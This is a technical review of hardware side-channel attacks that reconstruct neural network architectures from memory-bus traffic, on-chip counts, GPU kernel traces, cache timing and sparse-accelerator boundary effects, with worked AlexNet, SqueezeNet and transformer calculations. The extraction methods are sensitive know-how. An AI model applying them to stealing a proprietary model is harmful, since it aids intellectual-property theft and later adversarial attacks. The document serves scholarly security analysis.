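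$$\text{MACs} = W_{conv}^2 \times F^2 D_{in} D_{out} = W_{conv}^2 \times z^f$$

The observer already knows $z^f$, so she can learn only the width before pooling from the number of MACs. She doesn't need to know the chip's speed in advance, because she can compare layers. A candidate is implausible if the chip would have to run one layer several times as fast as the others.

This works well when the widths are very different. In AlexNet's second layer, 5×5 filters with a stride of 2 and no pooling would need 104 million MACs, less than a quarter of the 448 million in the real design. Timing also helps in the third layer if the observer considers the 26×26×64 input. Liu and colleagues' constraints would then allow 96 filters of width 12 with a stride of 1 and an output of 26×26×96. That layer would need about 598 million MACs, compared with 150 million for either the 3×3 or the 6×6 version.

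Timing is much less useful for choosing between the two main options in the second layer. The real design needs about 448 million MACs and the 10×10 version about 415 million, only 7% fewer. In the third layer, the 3×3 and 6×6 versions need the same number of MACs as each other.

An observer could detect a 7% difference from MACs alone only if the chip worked at a nearly constant rate. Weerasena and Mishra's cycle counts for AlexNet's convolutional layers suggest that the rate varies more than that. Dividing the MACs by the cycles gives 40 to 48 MACs per cycle for their design that keeps weights in place, and 21 to 36 for the one that keeps running sums in place.

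The rate varies because a layer rarely fits the processing array exactly. The running-sum design computes a block of output values 10 wide and 4 high at a time. A 13×13 feature map takes two blocks across and four down. Those blocks have room for 320 values but the map has only 169, so much of the array is idle.

An attacker who knows the design can calculate the expected number of cycles for each candidate instead of relying on MACs. On the running-sum design, this doesn't help with AlexNet's second layer, because a 27×27 map and a 26×26 map both take three blocks across and seven down. By Weerasena and Mishra's formula, both candidates would take about 12.9 million cycles. On the design that keeps weights in place, the real layer takes 11.2 million cycles, and a similar calculation gives about 10.4 million for the 10×10 version. The attacker could tell them apart there unless delays in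 external memory obscured the difference.

Execution time can also depend more on data transfers than on arithmetic, especially in fully connected layers. In *Emerging Opportunities and Challenges in Hardware Security*, Liu (2020) related the running time of convolutional layers on an ordinary processor to the expected number of cache misses, which are requests that the processor sends on to main memory. Weerasena and Mishra remove the remaining ambiguity with cycle-by-cycle counts of traffic inside the chip, which an observer of external memory does not have.

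### How the number of candidates grows

The observer works through the network from input to output. For each possible output of one layer, she solves the next layer's constraints with that output as the input. Finally, she joins the results into complete candidate architectures, in which every layer's output matches the next layer's input.

When layers have independent alternatives, the number of candidate architectures is the product of the number of possible designs for each layer. Ten layers with two possible designs each would give 1,024 candidates. In AlexNet, 5×5 filters in the second layer go only with 3×3 filters in the third, and 10×10 filters only with 6×6, so these two layers contribute two combinations instead of four. Both combinations produce the same 13×13×384 feature map, so the observer needs to solve the later layers only once and can attach the results to either.

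The last convolutional layer can leave more options open. AlexNet's fifth layer has a 13×13×384 input, 884,736 weights and 9,216 outputs, so the filter is half as wide as the output, with $F = k$, $W_{out} = 2k$ and $D_{out} = 2{,}304/k^2$. The filter can be at most 6.5 wide, so $k$ can be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The real layer has 3×3 filters and a 6×6×256 output, but 6×6 filters with a 12×12×64 output would give the same data sizes.

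The next layer is fully connected and treats the 9,216 values as a single list whatever their original shape, so the observer cannot use it to choose among these options. Assumptions about pooling can help narrow them. For example, with $k = 4$ the output would be eight wide, which is possible only if the pooling stride is 1.

Layers that shrink their input sharply also create uncertainty. AlexNet's first layer reduces the width from 227 to 27, and its ratio of filter width to output width is 11/27. Besides the real 11×11 filters, Liu and colleagues' constraints allow 24 filters of width 22, with a stride of 4, a total padding of 7 and a 54×54×24 output. This design would need about 102 million MACs, close to the real layer's 105 million. The real 27×27×96 is therefore only one of several possible input sizes for the second layer, and the final number of candidate architectures depends partly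 on which designs the observer considers plausible. Weerasena and Mishra cite 24 candidates for AlexNet from Hua, Zhang and Suh's attack.

A deeper network does not necessarily have more candidate architectures. Liu and colleagues simulated memory traces for four networks and counted both the feasibility problems they had to solve and the architectures that remained.

| Layers | Problems solved | Candidate architectures |
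|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 |

The seven-layer network had one candidate, while the four-layer network had four. The number of problems stayed close to the number of layers, so most layers had only one possible input shape. The seven-layer network involved one extra problem but still yielded one architecture, which would happen if an alternative shape appeared at one layer and was ruled out at the next. The networks were small and the traces noiseless, so the results show that the number of candidates can stay low, but not that it always will.

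Liu's dissertation makes a related point about an attack that uses the processor's cache. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with the number of layers, but the attack's running time grows only linearly, because the attacker solves each layer after finding its input. Linear running time depends on narrowing each layer to one candidate, or to a few with the same output. If many different outputs remain possible, the candidates multiply from layer to layer, and the work grows with them.

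An observer can narrow the possible architectures further by assuming that repeated modules are all the same version. SqueezeNet contains eight modules with the same general design. If the sizes allowed two versions of each, there would be $2^8 = 256$ combinations, but only two under this assumption. The assumption is reasonable because designers often repeat modules to keep a large network manageable, but it could exclude the correct architecture if the designer had adjusted the modules individually.

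Bypass connections restrict the candidates more tightly, because a network can add two feature maps value by value only if they have the same width and depth. A 28×28×128 output and a 14×14×512 output both contain 100,352 values, but the network could not add them this way. The observer can therefore discard any pair of candidates whose output shapes differ.

### What the sizes cannot show

An attacker cannot identify the activation functions from the sizes, because these functions change a feature map's values but not its size. Weerasena and Mishra assume that every hidden layer uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, because it was the only activation function they found built into the accelerators they reviewed. They suggest guessing the last layer's function from the network's task. A classifier with many categories usually ends with softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities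 and is normally computed by the host processor, outside the accelerator. If an accelerator had several activation functions, the attacker would have to observe which circuit was active inside the chip.

Data sizes also don't show which type of pooling a network uses. Taking the maximum of each window and taking the average produce feature maps of the same size, so an observer who finds the right window and stride may still choose the wrong operation.

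The attacker also cannot infer the weights' values from their number. Liu and colleagues therefore end the attack by training every remaining candidate and keeping the most accurate one. They note that it may not be the original architecture, but it can still classify images accurately enough for the attacker's purposes.

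## Experiments on accelerators running known networks

Hua, Zhang and Suh tested their method on AlexNet and on SqueezeNet, a compact classifier with bypasses and branches. For each network, the attack produced a short list of candidate architectures rather than a single one. Both architectures are public, so the researchers could check whether the correct one was on the list.

### The accelerator and its memory trace

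Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay report in *AI Attacks AI* that Hua, Zhang and Suh used Vivado HLS, a tool that turns program code into a circuit design, to build their own accelerator instead of using a commercial one. Hua's team recorded the accelerator's memory traffic with a hardware Trojan. The term normally means a malicious circuit hidden in a chip, but the team added this one to its own design.

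A recorder inside the design can capture every memory request in order. An outsider who taps the memory bus of a finished device might miss some requests or pick up traffic from other processors that share the memory. The experiment therefore tests whether an accelerator's traffic contains enough information to reconstruct a network, but not whether a customer could collect that traffic. Gupta and colleagues list both the Trojan and the custom platform, which is not in public use, as limitations of the study.

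Using public networks also has a drawback. Parts of the attack depend on judgement about which designs are plausible, such as how large a pooling window can be. Researchers who already know the architecture can't easily show that they would have made the same choices without knowing it. In a stricter test, one team would choose an unpublished architecture and another would try to recover it from the trace alone.

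### How AlexNet's 24 candidates arise

AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The fully connected layers have no unknowns left to solve for, so the candidate architectures differ only in their convolutional layers.

Hua, Zhang and Suh found two options for the first layer. Both have 96 filters of width 11 with a stride of 4 and produce a 27×27×96 output. One pads the image by 1 on each side and pools with 3×3 windows, while the other pads by 2 and pools with 4×4 windows. They need about 105 and 109 million MACs respectively, so execution time hardly distinguishes them. Neither exactly matches the real design, which has no padding. But with rounding, a padding of 1 gives the same width as no padding, so the first option presumably corresponds to the original.

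The second and third layers have two possible combinations, one with the real 5×5 and 3×3 filters and one with 10×10 and 6×6 filters. The fourth layer has only one option, with 384 filters of width 3. This layer keeps the feature map 13 wide, and any larger filter that matched the data sizes would require an output wider than the input.

The fifth layer has six options, so the total is 2 × 2 × 6 = 24. The last two columns below follow from the settings that Hua, Zhang and Suh list.

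| Filter width | Number of filters | Stride | Padding per side | Pooling | Output | Weights | MACs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (real design) | 256 | 1 | 1 | 3×3, stride 2 | 6×6×256 | 884,736 | 150 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 2 | None | 12×12×64 | 884,736 | 127 |
| 2 | 576 | 1 | 0 | 3×3, stride 3 | 4×4×576 | 884,736 | 127 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 2 | 0 | 2×2, stride 2 | 3×3×1,024 | **3,538,944** | 127 |
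| 3 | 1,024 | 2 | 0 | 4×4, stride 1 | 3×3×1,024 | **3,538,944** | 127 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 2 | 1 | 3×3, stride 2 | 3×3×1,024 | **3,538,944** | 173 |

All six options for the fifth layer produce 9,216 output values, but the three with 1,024 filters have four times as many weights as the real layer. An observer who counted the weight addresses would reject them. A misprinted filter width would not explain the mismatch, because a 3×3×1,024 output would need a filter width of 1.5 to match the real layer's weight count. Removing these three options leaves three possible designs for the fifth layer and 12 candidates for AlexNet instead of 24, so if they were included by mistake, the attack was more precise than it appeared.

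But the list leaves out some designs that fit. For example, the fifth layer could have 144 filters of width 4, a stride of 1, a padding of 1 on each side and 5×5 pooling windows that move one position at a time. This gives an 8×8×144 output, which also contains 9,216 values, and the layer would have 884,736 weights and need 127 million MACs. The pooling is unusual, but so is the 4×4 window with a stride of 1 that Hua, Zhang and Suh accepted. The size constraints also allow the first layer to have 24 filters of width 22. So the list's total of 24 depends on assumptions about which designs are sensible, as well as on the trace.

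All 24 candidates have the same number and order of layers, the same fully connected layers, the same 11×11 filters in the first layer, and 384 filters in each of the third and fourth layers. Even an attacker who picked the wrong candidate would know most of AlexNet's structure.

### What the candidates' accuracy shows

Hua, Zhang and Suh then trained the 24 candidates and measured their top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images for which a network's first guess is correct. The results ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%, and half of the candidates scored below 53%. Judging by the labels on their chart, the original network scored 57.3% and came fourth, behind candidates with 57.7%, 57.9% and 58.8%.

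An attacker who kept the most accurate network, as Liu and colleagues describe, would therefore choose the wrong architecture. Her network would still be a good classifier, 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the target. But the mistake would matter if she wanted to craft adversarial images, because higher accuracy does not make a substitute more similar to the target.

Six candidates scored within 1.5 points of the original. Retraining the same network from different random starting weights can shift its accuracy slightly, so the order of the leading candidates might change in a second run. The 12-point gap between the best and worst candidates is much harder to attribute to chance, so training is a reasonable way to discard the weakest ones.

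The doubtful fifth-layer options appear in 12 of the 24 candidates, and the chart does not show which architecture achieved which accuracy. Some or all of the three candidates that were more accurate than the original might therefore have a fifth layer with too many weights to match the trace.

AlexNet's training images are public, so Hua, Zhang and Suh could train the candidates on suitable data. If the owner of a commercial model keeps its training data secret, an attacker would have to compare the candidates on other data, and a different architecture might perform best.

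Later researchers have described the result very differently. Mohammadi and colleagues write that the attack can reconstruct networks like AlexNet and SqueezeNet "with high fidelity". *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that the attack can reveal a CNN's architecture and parameters. Weerasena and Mishra describe its output as a large set of possible structures for a single network. Twenty-four candidates are very few compared with the number of networks someone could design, but many for an attacker who needs the exact architecture. "High fidelity" describes the recovered number and order of layers more accurately than the recovered settings of each layer.

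### SqueezeNet and its repeated modules

SqueezeNet has a convolutional layer at each end and eight "fire modules" in between. Each module starts with a layer of 1×1 filters, which reduces the depth of the feature map. Two more layers, one with 1×1 filters and one with 3×3 filters, then read the reduced map, and the network joins their outputs along the depth. Hua, Zhang and Suh also describe three bypasses between modules that are not next to each other.

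The researchers knew of no accelerator with dedicated hardware for a fire module, so they assumed that the chip would compute the module's three convolutional layers one after another. The memory trace would then show two layers reading the same reduced map, followed by a module that reads both outputs. They also assumed, following the software frameworks Caffe and TensorFlow, that the accelerator handles each bypass as a separate addition.

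Under these assumptions, the read-after-write dependencies reveal how the modules connect. If an accelerator added the older feature map while still computing the newer one, the addition would not appear as a separate step. The accelerator would still have to read the older map from memory unless it had kept a copy on the chip, so that read could still reveal the bypass.

The data sizes allowed nine configurations for the first layer, 12 for the fire modules and two for the last layer. Hua, Zhang and Suh give the total number of valid combinations as 329. This presumably includes only combinations in which each layer's output fits the next layer's input, since 9 × 12 × 2 is 216, and 12 independent options for each of the eight modules would give more than seven billion combinations. They call testing all the valid combinations "expensive".

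They then assumed that all eight modules have the same structure. Only one configuration of the modules and one of the last layer fit this assumption, which leaves nine candidates, one for each version of the first layer. The assumption must concern settings such as filter width, stride and padding, because SqueezeNet's later modules have more filters than its earlier ones.

This assumption removes 320 of the 329 candidates. It is correct for SqueezeNet, but an attacker facing an unknown network would have to guess whether it applied.

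### Screening candidates with short training runs

Training every candidate in full takes a lot of computing power. SqueezeNet's designers trained it for around 70 epochs, or passes through the training set. Hua, Zhang and Suh trained the nine candidates for only three epochs each and compared their top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The accuracies already differed clearly, and the researchers concluded that an attacker could quickly discard the unpromising candidates.

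Screening nine candidates instead of all 329 combinations greatly reduces the computation the attack needs. Training each of the nine for three epochs takes 27 epochs in total, less than half of one full training run. Screening all 329 at three epochs each would take 987 epochs, or about 14 full runs. An attacker with that much computing power might not need to assume that the modules have the same structure.

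A three-epoch test favours networks that learn quickly, which are not always the most accurate after full training. The attacker would be safer using it to remove the weakest candidates than to choose the best one. It would probably not separate AlexNet's leading candidates, which were similar in accuracy even at the end of training. In their survey, Liu and colleagues also describe short training as a way to discard candidates with low accuracy.

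### Simulated traces of four small networks

In *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Liu and colleagues simulated four small networks as a baseline for their proposed defence. Each network had between one and eight candidate architectures.

The smallest network takes a 28×28 greyscale image and has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The next takes a 32×32 greyscale image and has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The third, which had only one candidate, takes a 32×32 colour image and has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The largest takes a 64×64 colour image and has five convolutional and three fully connected layers.

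The simulator uses the same simple memory layout that the attack assumes, so it is a good test of whether the equations have only a few solutions. It doesn't test how well the attack would work with block transfers, missing requests or partial sums in external memory. The simulated attack also did not use execution time to eliminate candidates, so an attacker who could measure time accurately might get a shorter list.

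The single candidate for the third network is surprising. Suppose one of its layers uses 3×3 filters to reduce a feature map's width from 32 to 16. The layer could have a stride of 1 and a total padding of 2, which keeps the width at 32, and then pool with 2×2 windows. It could also have a stride of 2, a total padding of 1 and no pooling. Both designs have the same data sizes and satisfy Liu and colleagues' constraints.

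A count of one therefore suggests either that the network does not reduce its feature maps in this way, or that the researchers counted all designs sharing the same layer dimensions as one candidate. They describe the four networks only by their inputs and numbers of layers, so it is hard to tell which is right. It is also unclear whether their count of eight for the largest network can be compared with the 24 for AlexNet, which has the same numbers of convolutional and fully connected layers.

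Liu and colleagues counted the candidates but did not report their accuracy after training. The evidence for choosing a candidate by its accuracy therefore comes only from AlexNet and SqueezeNet. Seven years after the original experiments, Mohammadi and colleagues still used them as their only detailed example of an attack based on memory access patterns.

### Skipped zeros and the weights

The weight leak that Hua, Zhang and Suh found affects accelerators that save memory traffic by writing only the non-zero values after ReLU, so the amount of data written reveals how many outputs are above zero. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, which is a learned constant. As the attacker changes the input, an output switches between zero and non-zero when the weighted sum cancels out the bias. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) explains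 that the attacker infers the weights by controlling when these non-zero values appear. She learns the ratio of each weight to the bias, but not their values. She needs to observe only the writes, but Gupta and colleagues point out that she must also be able to control the pruning threshold, below which the accelerator treats a value as zero.

Skipping zeros can also reveal part of the architecture. *SparseLock* (2023), which proposes a defence, describes a later attack on accelerators designed for sparse networks, in which many values are zero. At the edge of a feature map, part of the filter extends beyond the input and does not contribute to the output, so the number of non-zero values differs between the edge and the centre. This difference reveals information about the filter's dimensions. Knowing the filter width would be enough to distinguish the 5×5 and 10×10 filters in AlexNet's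 second layer. But an attacker would first have to work out the full size of each feature map, because the number of values written to memory would no longer equal that size.

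## Experiments on other kinds of processor

Hua, Zhang and Suh narrowed AlexNet to 24 candidate architectures using only the traffic between the accelerator and its external memory. Weerasena and Mishra narrowed it to one by also counting reads and writes inside the chip. Other researchers have worked with hardware that makes recovery harder, such as GPUs whose caches hide part of the traffic and accelerators that compress their data.

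### Traffic inside the accelerator

Weerasena and Mishra studied a weight-stationary design, which keeps the weights in place, and an output-stationary design, which keeps the running sums in place. The weight-stationary chip groups its processing elements into arrays that each work on a different filter. All the arrays receive the same inputs, and neighbouring elements pass inputs along as the filter slides, so the chip fetches only a few new values from its global buffer in each clock cycle.

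In each cycle, the output-stationary chip sends one weight to all the elements, and each element multiplies it by a different input. Each array computes part of one row of the output.

Both designs produce regular patterns on the links between the global buffer and the processing elements. These patterns are useful in cases such as AlexNet's second layer, where the main options from external traffic alone were 5×5 filters with an output 27 wide before pooling, and 10×10 filters with an output 26 wide.

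On a simulated weight-stationary chip with four arrays of 12 elements, the first cycle of this layer reads 40 weights and 10 inputs. Since the arrays share their inputs, all four must be active, each using 10 elements. The next cycle reads only two new inputs, because the elements reuse the other eight. This continues until the filter reaches the end of a row and the chip loads 10 new inputs. Each row takes 27 cycles, so the output is 27 wide before pooling, which contradicts the 26-wide option.

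The attacker can also work out the filter's width, stride and padding from the same counts. This chip loads only whole filter rows into an array, so the filter width must divide 10, which rules out widths of 4 and 8. The number of new inputs per cycle equals the stride times the number of filter rows in the array. With a width of 2, the array would hold at least five rows, so two new inputs per cycle would mean a stride of less than 1. With a width of 10, it would hold one row and the stride would be 2, but a 27-wide output would then need 17.5 columns of padding on each side. A width of 5 gives two rows, a stride of 1 and a padding of 2, which matches the real design. The attacker needs cycle-by-cycle counts for only the first row of output, whereas the whole layer takes about 11.2 million cycles.

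On the output-stationary chip, the attacker counts how many weights the accelerator reads before it writes its first output value. Each output value needs $F^2 D_{in}$ weights, so dividing the count by the input depth gives $F^2$. For AlexNet's first layer, the count is 363 and the input depth is 3, so $F^2 = 121$ and the filters are 11×11. For the fifth layer, the count is 3,456 and the input depth is 384, so $F^2 = 9$ and the filters are 3×3, which rules out the alternatives with 2×2 and 6×6 filters.

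The attacker can infer the stride from the order in which the chip uses the weights. In the first layer, the chip uses the fifth weight in a filter row and then the first, because a stride of 4 lets each element reuse the input that its neighbour has just finished with. The addresses of the two weights therefore differ by four, which matches the stride. The attacker can then try each possible padding and check whether it would produce the 290,400 values that the chip writes to its buffer before pooling.

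### One architecture for each network

Weerasena and Mishra tested this method on LeNet (a small network for reading digits), AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2 (an object detector with 23 convolutional layers). They simulated six accelerators, three of each design, with between 16 and 240 processing elements. In every case they recovered a single architecture, which was correct. They say that Hua, Zhang and Suh's attack left six candidates for LeNet, although their results table lists zero.

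They ran each test ten times on a simulator without noise, which produces the same counts every time, so the repeats add little. They also built two of the weight-stationary designs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, and recovered the same four architectures. They recorded the traffic by adding two counting circuits to their own design, so this experiment, like Hua, Zhang and Suh's, tests what the traffic reveals, not how easily an outsider could record it.

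The single answer also depends on how the attacker treats rounding. AlexNet's first pooling layer reduces the width from 55 to 27. Weerasena and Mishra's search starts with 2×2 windows and a stride of 2, which give a width of 27.5, so it rejects them and moves to the correct 3×3 windows. But software that rounds down would also get 27 from the 2×2 windows and write the same number of values, so the counts cannot distinguish the two designs. The search picks the right one because it assumes exact division, and the same is true of AlexNet's other two pooling layers. That assumption would make the method reject the real design of ResNet's first layer, where the output width depends on rounding.

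The main drawback of the extra precision is that the attacker has to observe links inside the chip. Weerasena and Mishra suggest that she could do this by tampering with the chip during design or manufacture, probing it with laboratory equipment, or controlling firmware that can read its performance counters. She must also know the number and size of the arrays, how the chip assigns work to them, and the capacity of the links. This information is public for some designs.

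Weerasena and Mishra propose extending the method to MAERI, an accelerator that can change the size of its arrays, by reading the configuration messages that the chip receives before each layer. Such messages could disclose some of a layer's settings directly, so an attacker who can read them might not need to count anything.

They say that their method does not directly apply to networks with sparse layers, such as SqueezeNet, whereas Hua, Zhang and Suh's attack on external traffic narrowed SqueezeNet's architecture to nine candidates.

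### Noisy traces from a GPU

A GPU runs each layer as one or more kernels, small programs that run in sequence. According to Hu and colleagues, a single convolutional layer can become more than ten kernels, and Nvidia's software library picks one of seven ways to compute it at run time. A typical network uses between 65 and 1,500 kernels. The library also writes temporary data, and the cache serves some reads before they reach memory, so an observer cannot just mark a new layer at each read-after-write dependency.

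Hu and colleagues instead trained a model to recognise the layers. For each kernel they recorded the running time, the amounts of data read and written, and the ratio of input to output. When they had memory addresses, they also recorded how far back in the sequence the kernel's inputs had been produced. Using these measurements to classify each kernel on its own gave the wrong answer about 30% of the time, and about half the time for the most complicated networks.

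The order of the layers helps correct these mistakes. Designers often follow a convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales the values, and then ReLU, but they rarely put a fully connected layer directly after one. Hu and colleagues compared this to speech recognition, where the surrounding words help a listener make out an unclear one. They borrowed a standard speech-recognition model, which estimates the probability of each layer type at each step and then searches for the most probable sequence. They trained and validated it on 8,500 randomly generated networks.

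They measured accuracy by the layer error rate, which is the number of layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the length of the true sequence:

$$\text{Layer error rate} = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{replacements}}{\text{number of layers in the true sequence}}$$

| Network | Addresses available | Layer error rate |
|---|---|---|
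| AlexNet | No | 0.020 |
| VGG-19 | No | 0.017 |
| ResNet-34 | Yes | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | Yes | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 0.068 |
| NASNet (large) | Yes | 0.144 |

An error rate of 0.068 means about seven corrections per 100 layers. NASNet, whose layout comes from an automated search, needs about one correction for every seven layers. In the ResNet examples that Hu and colleagues show in detail, the mistakes are missing or extra batch normalisation and ReLU layers. These layers do not change the size of a feature map, so getting them wrong does less harm than missing a convolution would.

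Addresses improved the predicted sequence only slightly. On random networks with both bypasses and branches, the error rate was 0.12 without addresses and 0.10 with them. Addresses were mainly useful for showing how the layers connect. Without them, Hu and colleagues could reconstruct only simple chains.

Random errors of 5% in the measurements gave an average error rate of 0.08, and errors of 30% raised it to 0.16. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model is not sensitive to noise. Although the error rate doubled, most of the sequence was still correct.

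### What the GPU attack leaves uncertain

The GPU attack is much less precise about the dimensions of each layer. Hu and colleagues estimated feature map sizes from the ReLU kernels, because more than 98% of those kernels' reads missed the cache and went to memory. In their ResNet-18 example, the estimate for the first feature map was 803,008 values, and the true size was 802,816. For the last group of layers, the estimate was 25,280 and the true size was 25,088.

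These errors are below 1%, but the equations for layer dimensions rely on exact whole numbers. With a depth of 64, an estimate of 803,008 gives a width of about 112.01. An attacker could round this to the correct 112, but having to allow similar errors in every equation would let more designs fit. Hu and colleagues assumed a stride of 1, tried common filter widths and picked at random from the designs that fit, without trying to find the exact dimensions.

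They then tested whether such an approximate copy was good enough to make adversarial images. They trained four substitutes with the recovered layer sequence but different dimensions, and used them to craft images meant to make ResNet-18 predict a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The test covered 100 images from each of ten classes. The attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with at most 25.5% for substitutes from unrelated families.

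A fairer comparison is with an attacker who guesses that the target is some kind of ResNet. Attacks using four larger ResNets had a success rate of 43%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from knowing the family, and the rest from the recovered details. ResNet-18 was not among the four, so the test does not show whether the recovered copies worked better than the public original would have.

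Hu and colleagues used a commercial Nvidia K40 GPU with ordinary software, which makes their experiment more realistic than one on a custom accelerator. However, they used Nvidia's profiling tool, which reads counters built into the GPU, to imitate what someone on the memory bus would see, and did not attach anything to the bus itself. The attacker would also have to train her model on a similar GPU with similar software, because the model learns how a particular system turns layers into kernels.

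### Networks that a compiler has optimised

A compiler can merge a convolution with the batch normalisation and ReLU that follow it, so that one kernel replaces three. A model trained on separate kernels would not recognise the merged kernel, and Hu and colleagues' size estimates would fail because there would be no separate ReLU kernels to measure. Hu and colleagues suggested in 2020 that this kind of optimisation might make an attack harder. Sun and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that addresses this problem.

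Merging these operations should be less of an obstacle to an attacker who uses read-after-write dependencies on an accelerator. Hua, Zhang and Suh's method already treats a convolution and the operations after it as one step, and the accelerator still writes the result to memory before the next convolution. The dependency disappears only if the compiler also merges successive convolutions.

### Pruned networks and compressed data

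Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero, and a sparse accelerator saves memory by storing only the remaining weights. This breaks the link between the size of a layer's data and its shape. *HuffDuff* by Yang, Nair and Lis (2023), the attack on sparse accelerators mentioned earlier, partly restores that link. *SparseLock* credits them with pointing out that the earlier attacks do not work on sparse or compressed networks.

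Suppose that pruning leaves 30% of the 614,400 weights in AlexNet's second layer. The accelerator would store 184,320 weights, along with some record of their positions. An observer who took 184,320 for the full number and divided it by the input depth of 96 would get $F^2 D_{out} = 1{,}920$. The observer would then rule out the real filter width of 5, because 1,920 is not divisible by 25, but would keep the incorrect widths of 2, 4 and 8. Compressed feature maps are also hard to use, because the number of non-zero values changes with the input.

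*HuffDuff* gets around this with the boundary effect, the difference in the number of non-zero values between the edge and the centre of a feature map. To see how this can reveal a filter's width, suppose an attacker submits a black image with one bright pixel, and the layer has 5×5 filters, a stride of 1 and a padding of 2. The pixel affects a 5×5 patch of the output. If she moves the pixel sideways within the middle of the image, the patch moves too, but the number of non-zero outputs stays the same.

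When the pixel is in one of the two columns nearest the edge, part of the patch falls outside the output and the count can change. With 3×3 filters and a padding of 1, this happens only in the outermost column. In general, the count can change in $F - 1 - P$ columns on each side, where $F$ is the filter width and $P$ is the padding on that side. The attacker learns this number without knowing how many weights the layer had before pruning.

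A single test could mislead her, because the outputs that fall outside might all have been zero. Trying different pixel values and positions would reduce that risk. Deeper layers are harder to probe because the earlier filters have already spread the patch, so she would have to start with the first layer and work forwards.

The boundary effect does not reveal the number of filters. *SparseLock* lists timing as the attack's other source of information. Timing can help because an accelerator that compresses its output may still have to examine every value, including the zeros. If it does so at a steady rate, the time taken depends on the full size of the feature map, even though the amount of data written does not.

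Attacking a sparse accelerator is more demanding than attacking an ordinary one, because the attacker has to submit many chosen images and compare the results. On an ordinary accelerator, she can get the sizes from a single run of the network on any image. Limiting the number or type of inputs would therefore hinder her much more on a sparse accelerator.

### Cache attacks on shared processors

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, pursued the same aim through the cache of an ordinary processor. The attacker runs her own program on the same chip as the network, for example on a rented cloud server, and times her own memory accesses to detect when the network uses particular parts of the cache. Common software turns each convolution into a multiplication of two large matrices and processes them in blocks of a known size, so she can estimate the dimensions of the matrices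 by counting the blocks. One input matrix has $F^2 D_{in}$ rows, and since she knows $D_{in}$ from the previous layer, she can calculate the filter width $F$. For a VGG network, this reduced more than $10^{35}$ possible architectures to 16. The attacker must share a processor with the target and know which software library it uses, but she needs no access to the memory bus. *DeepTheft* (2023), which presents an attack based on power consumption, classes the attack on accelerator memory traffic as one that requires physical access.

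### Newer networks and transformers

These experiments cover a narrow range of hardware and networks. In *SoK*, a review of neural-network hardware attacks and defences, Potluri and Koushanfar found that 64% of the published work concerned processors that carry out operations one at a time. They see this as a significant gap because parallel accelerators dominate current products. Weerasena and Mishra, and Hu and colleagues, tested only networks that process images, the newest of which date from the late 2010s.

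Mohammadi and colleagues list threats to transformers, the type of network behind large language models, as a subject for future research. They also warn that variable input sizes, mixed numerical precision and compiler optimisation make traces harder to interpret. All three are common when transformers run.

The arithmetic itself would be simpler than for a CNN. Much of a transformer consists of layers that multiply every item in a sequence by the same matrix of weights. If the sequence has $n$ items, and the layer turns $d_{in}$ values per item into $d_{out}$, then

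$$z^{in} = n\,d_{in}, \qquad z^{f} = d_{in}\,d_{out}, \qquad z^{out} = n\,d_{out}$$

and therefore

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{z^{in} z^{out}}{z^{f}}}$$

For example, if a layer has 98,304 inputs, 589,824 weights and 98,304 outputs, the sequence has 128 items, each with 768 values before and after the layer. These are the only possible dimensions because the layer has no stride, padding or pooling.

The attention step, in which a transformer compares the items in a sequence with one another, would be harder to recover. It usually divides the work among several "heads", each of which makes its own comparisons. With 12 heads and 128 items, there are 12 × 128 × 128 = 196,608 comparison scores. If the accelerator writes them all to memory, the observer can divide by 128² to find the number of heads. Many implementations keep the scores on the chip, however, and the observer can't then work out the number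 of heads from the sizes of the surrounding layers, which would be the same with 8 heads or 16.

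## Evidence from commercial hardware

None of the experiments described so far involved attaching equipment to the memory bus of a finished product. Hua, Zhang and Suh put a recorder inside their own accelerator, and Hu and colleagues used counters built into a GPU. Other researchers have tapped the memory bus of commercial processors, but to recover text and encryption keys rather than neural network architectures.

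The attacks targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs), also called enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its customers compute. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the customer's code.

### Recording addresses from a processor

The attacker in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) is the closest match to Hua, Zhang and Suh's. In this attack, called Membuster, the researchers placed a device between a memory module and its socket to copy the signals that passed through. The computer had an ordinary Intel processor and standard DDR4 memory. Its enclave encrypted the data, but the researchers could still record the time and address of every request that reached the memory,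 and whether it was a read or a write. Each address identified a 64-byte block.

The attack was tested on two programs, neither of which contained a neural network. Hunspell, a spell checker, looks up each word at particular addresses in its dictionary, so the addresses reveal the words in a confidential document. Memcached, a database, was used as an index of emails, where the addresses reveal the keywords. A single run of each program leaked most of the sensitive data.

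Lee, Jung and colleagues found commercial recorders that cost $6,500 or $8,000 a month to rent, and one that cost $170,000 to buy. By their figures for a common type of DDR4 memory, the $170,000 recorder could hold about 14 seconds of address traffic, and the $6,500 rental could hold just under one second. Either duration would usually be long enough for a CNN to classify an image.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine, and Membuster also required control of the operating system. The bus carries requests from every program, so the researchers modified a driver to find out which addresses belonged to the target program. They also worked out how their processor rearranges addresses, since Intel does not publish the rule. Someone who owns the machine can do this, as can some employees of a cloud provider.

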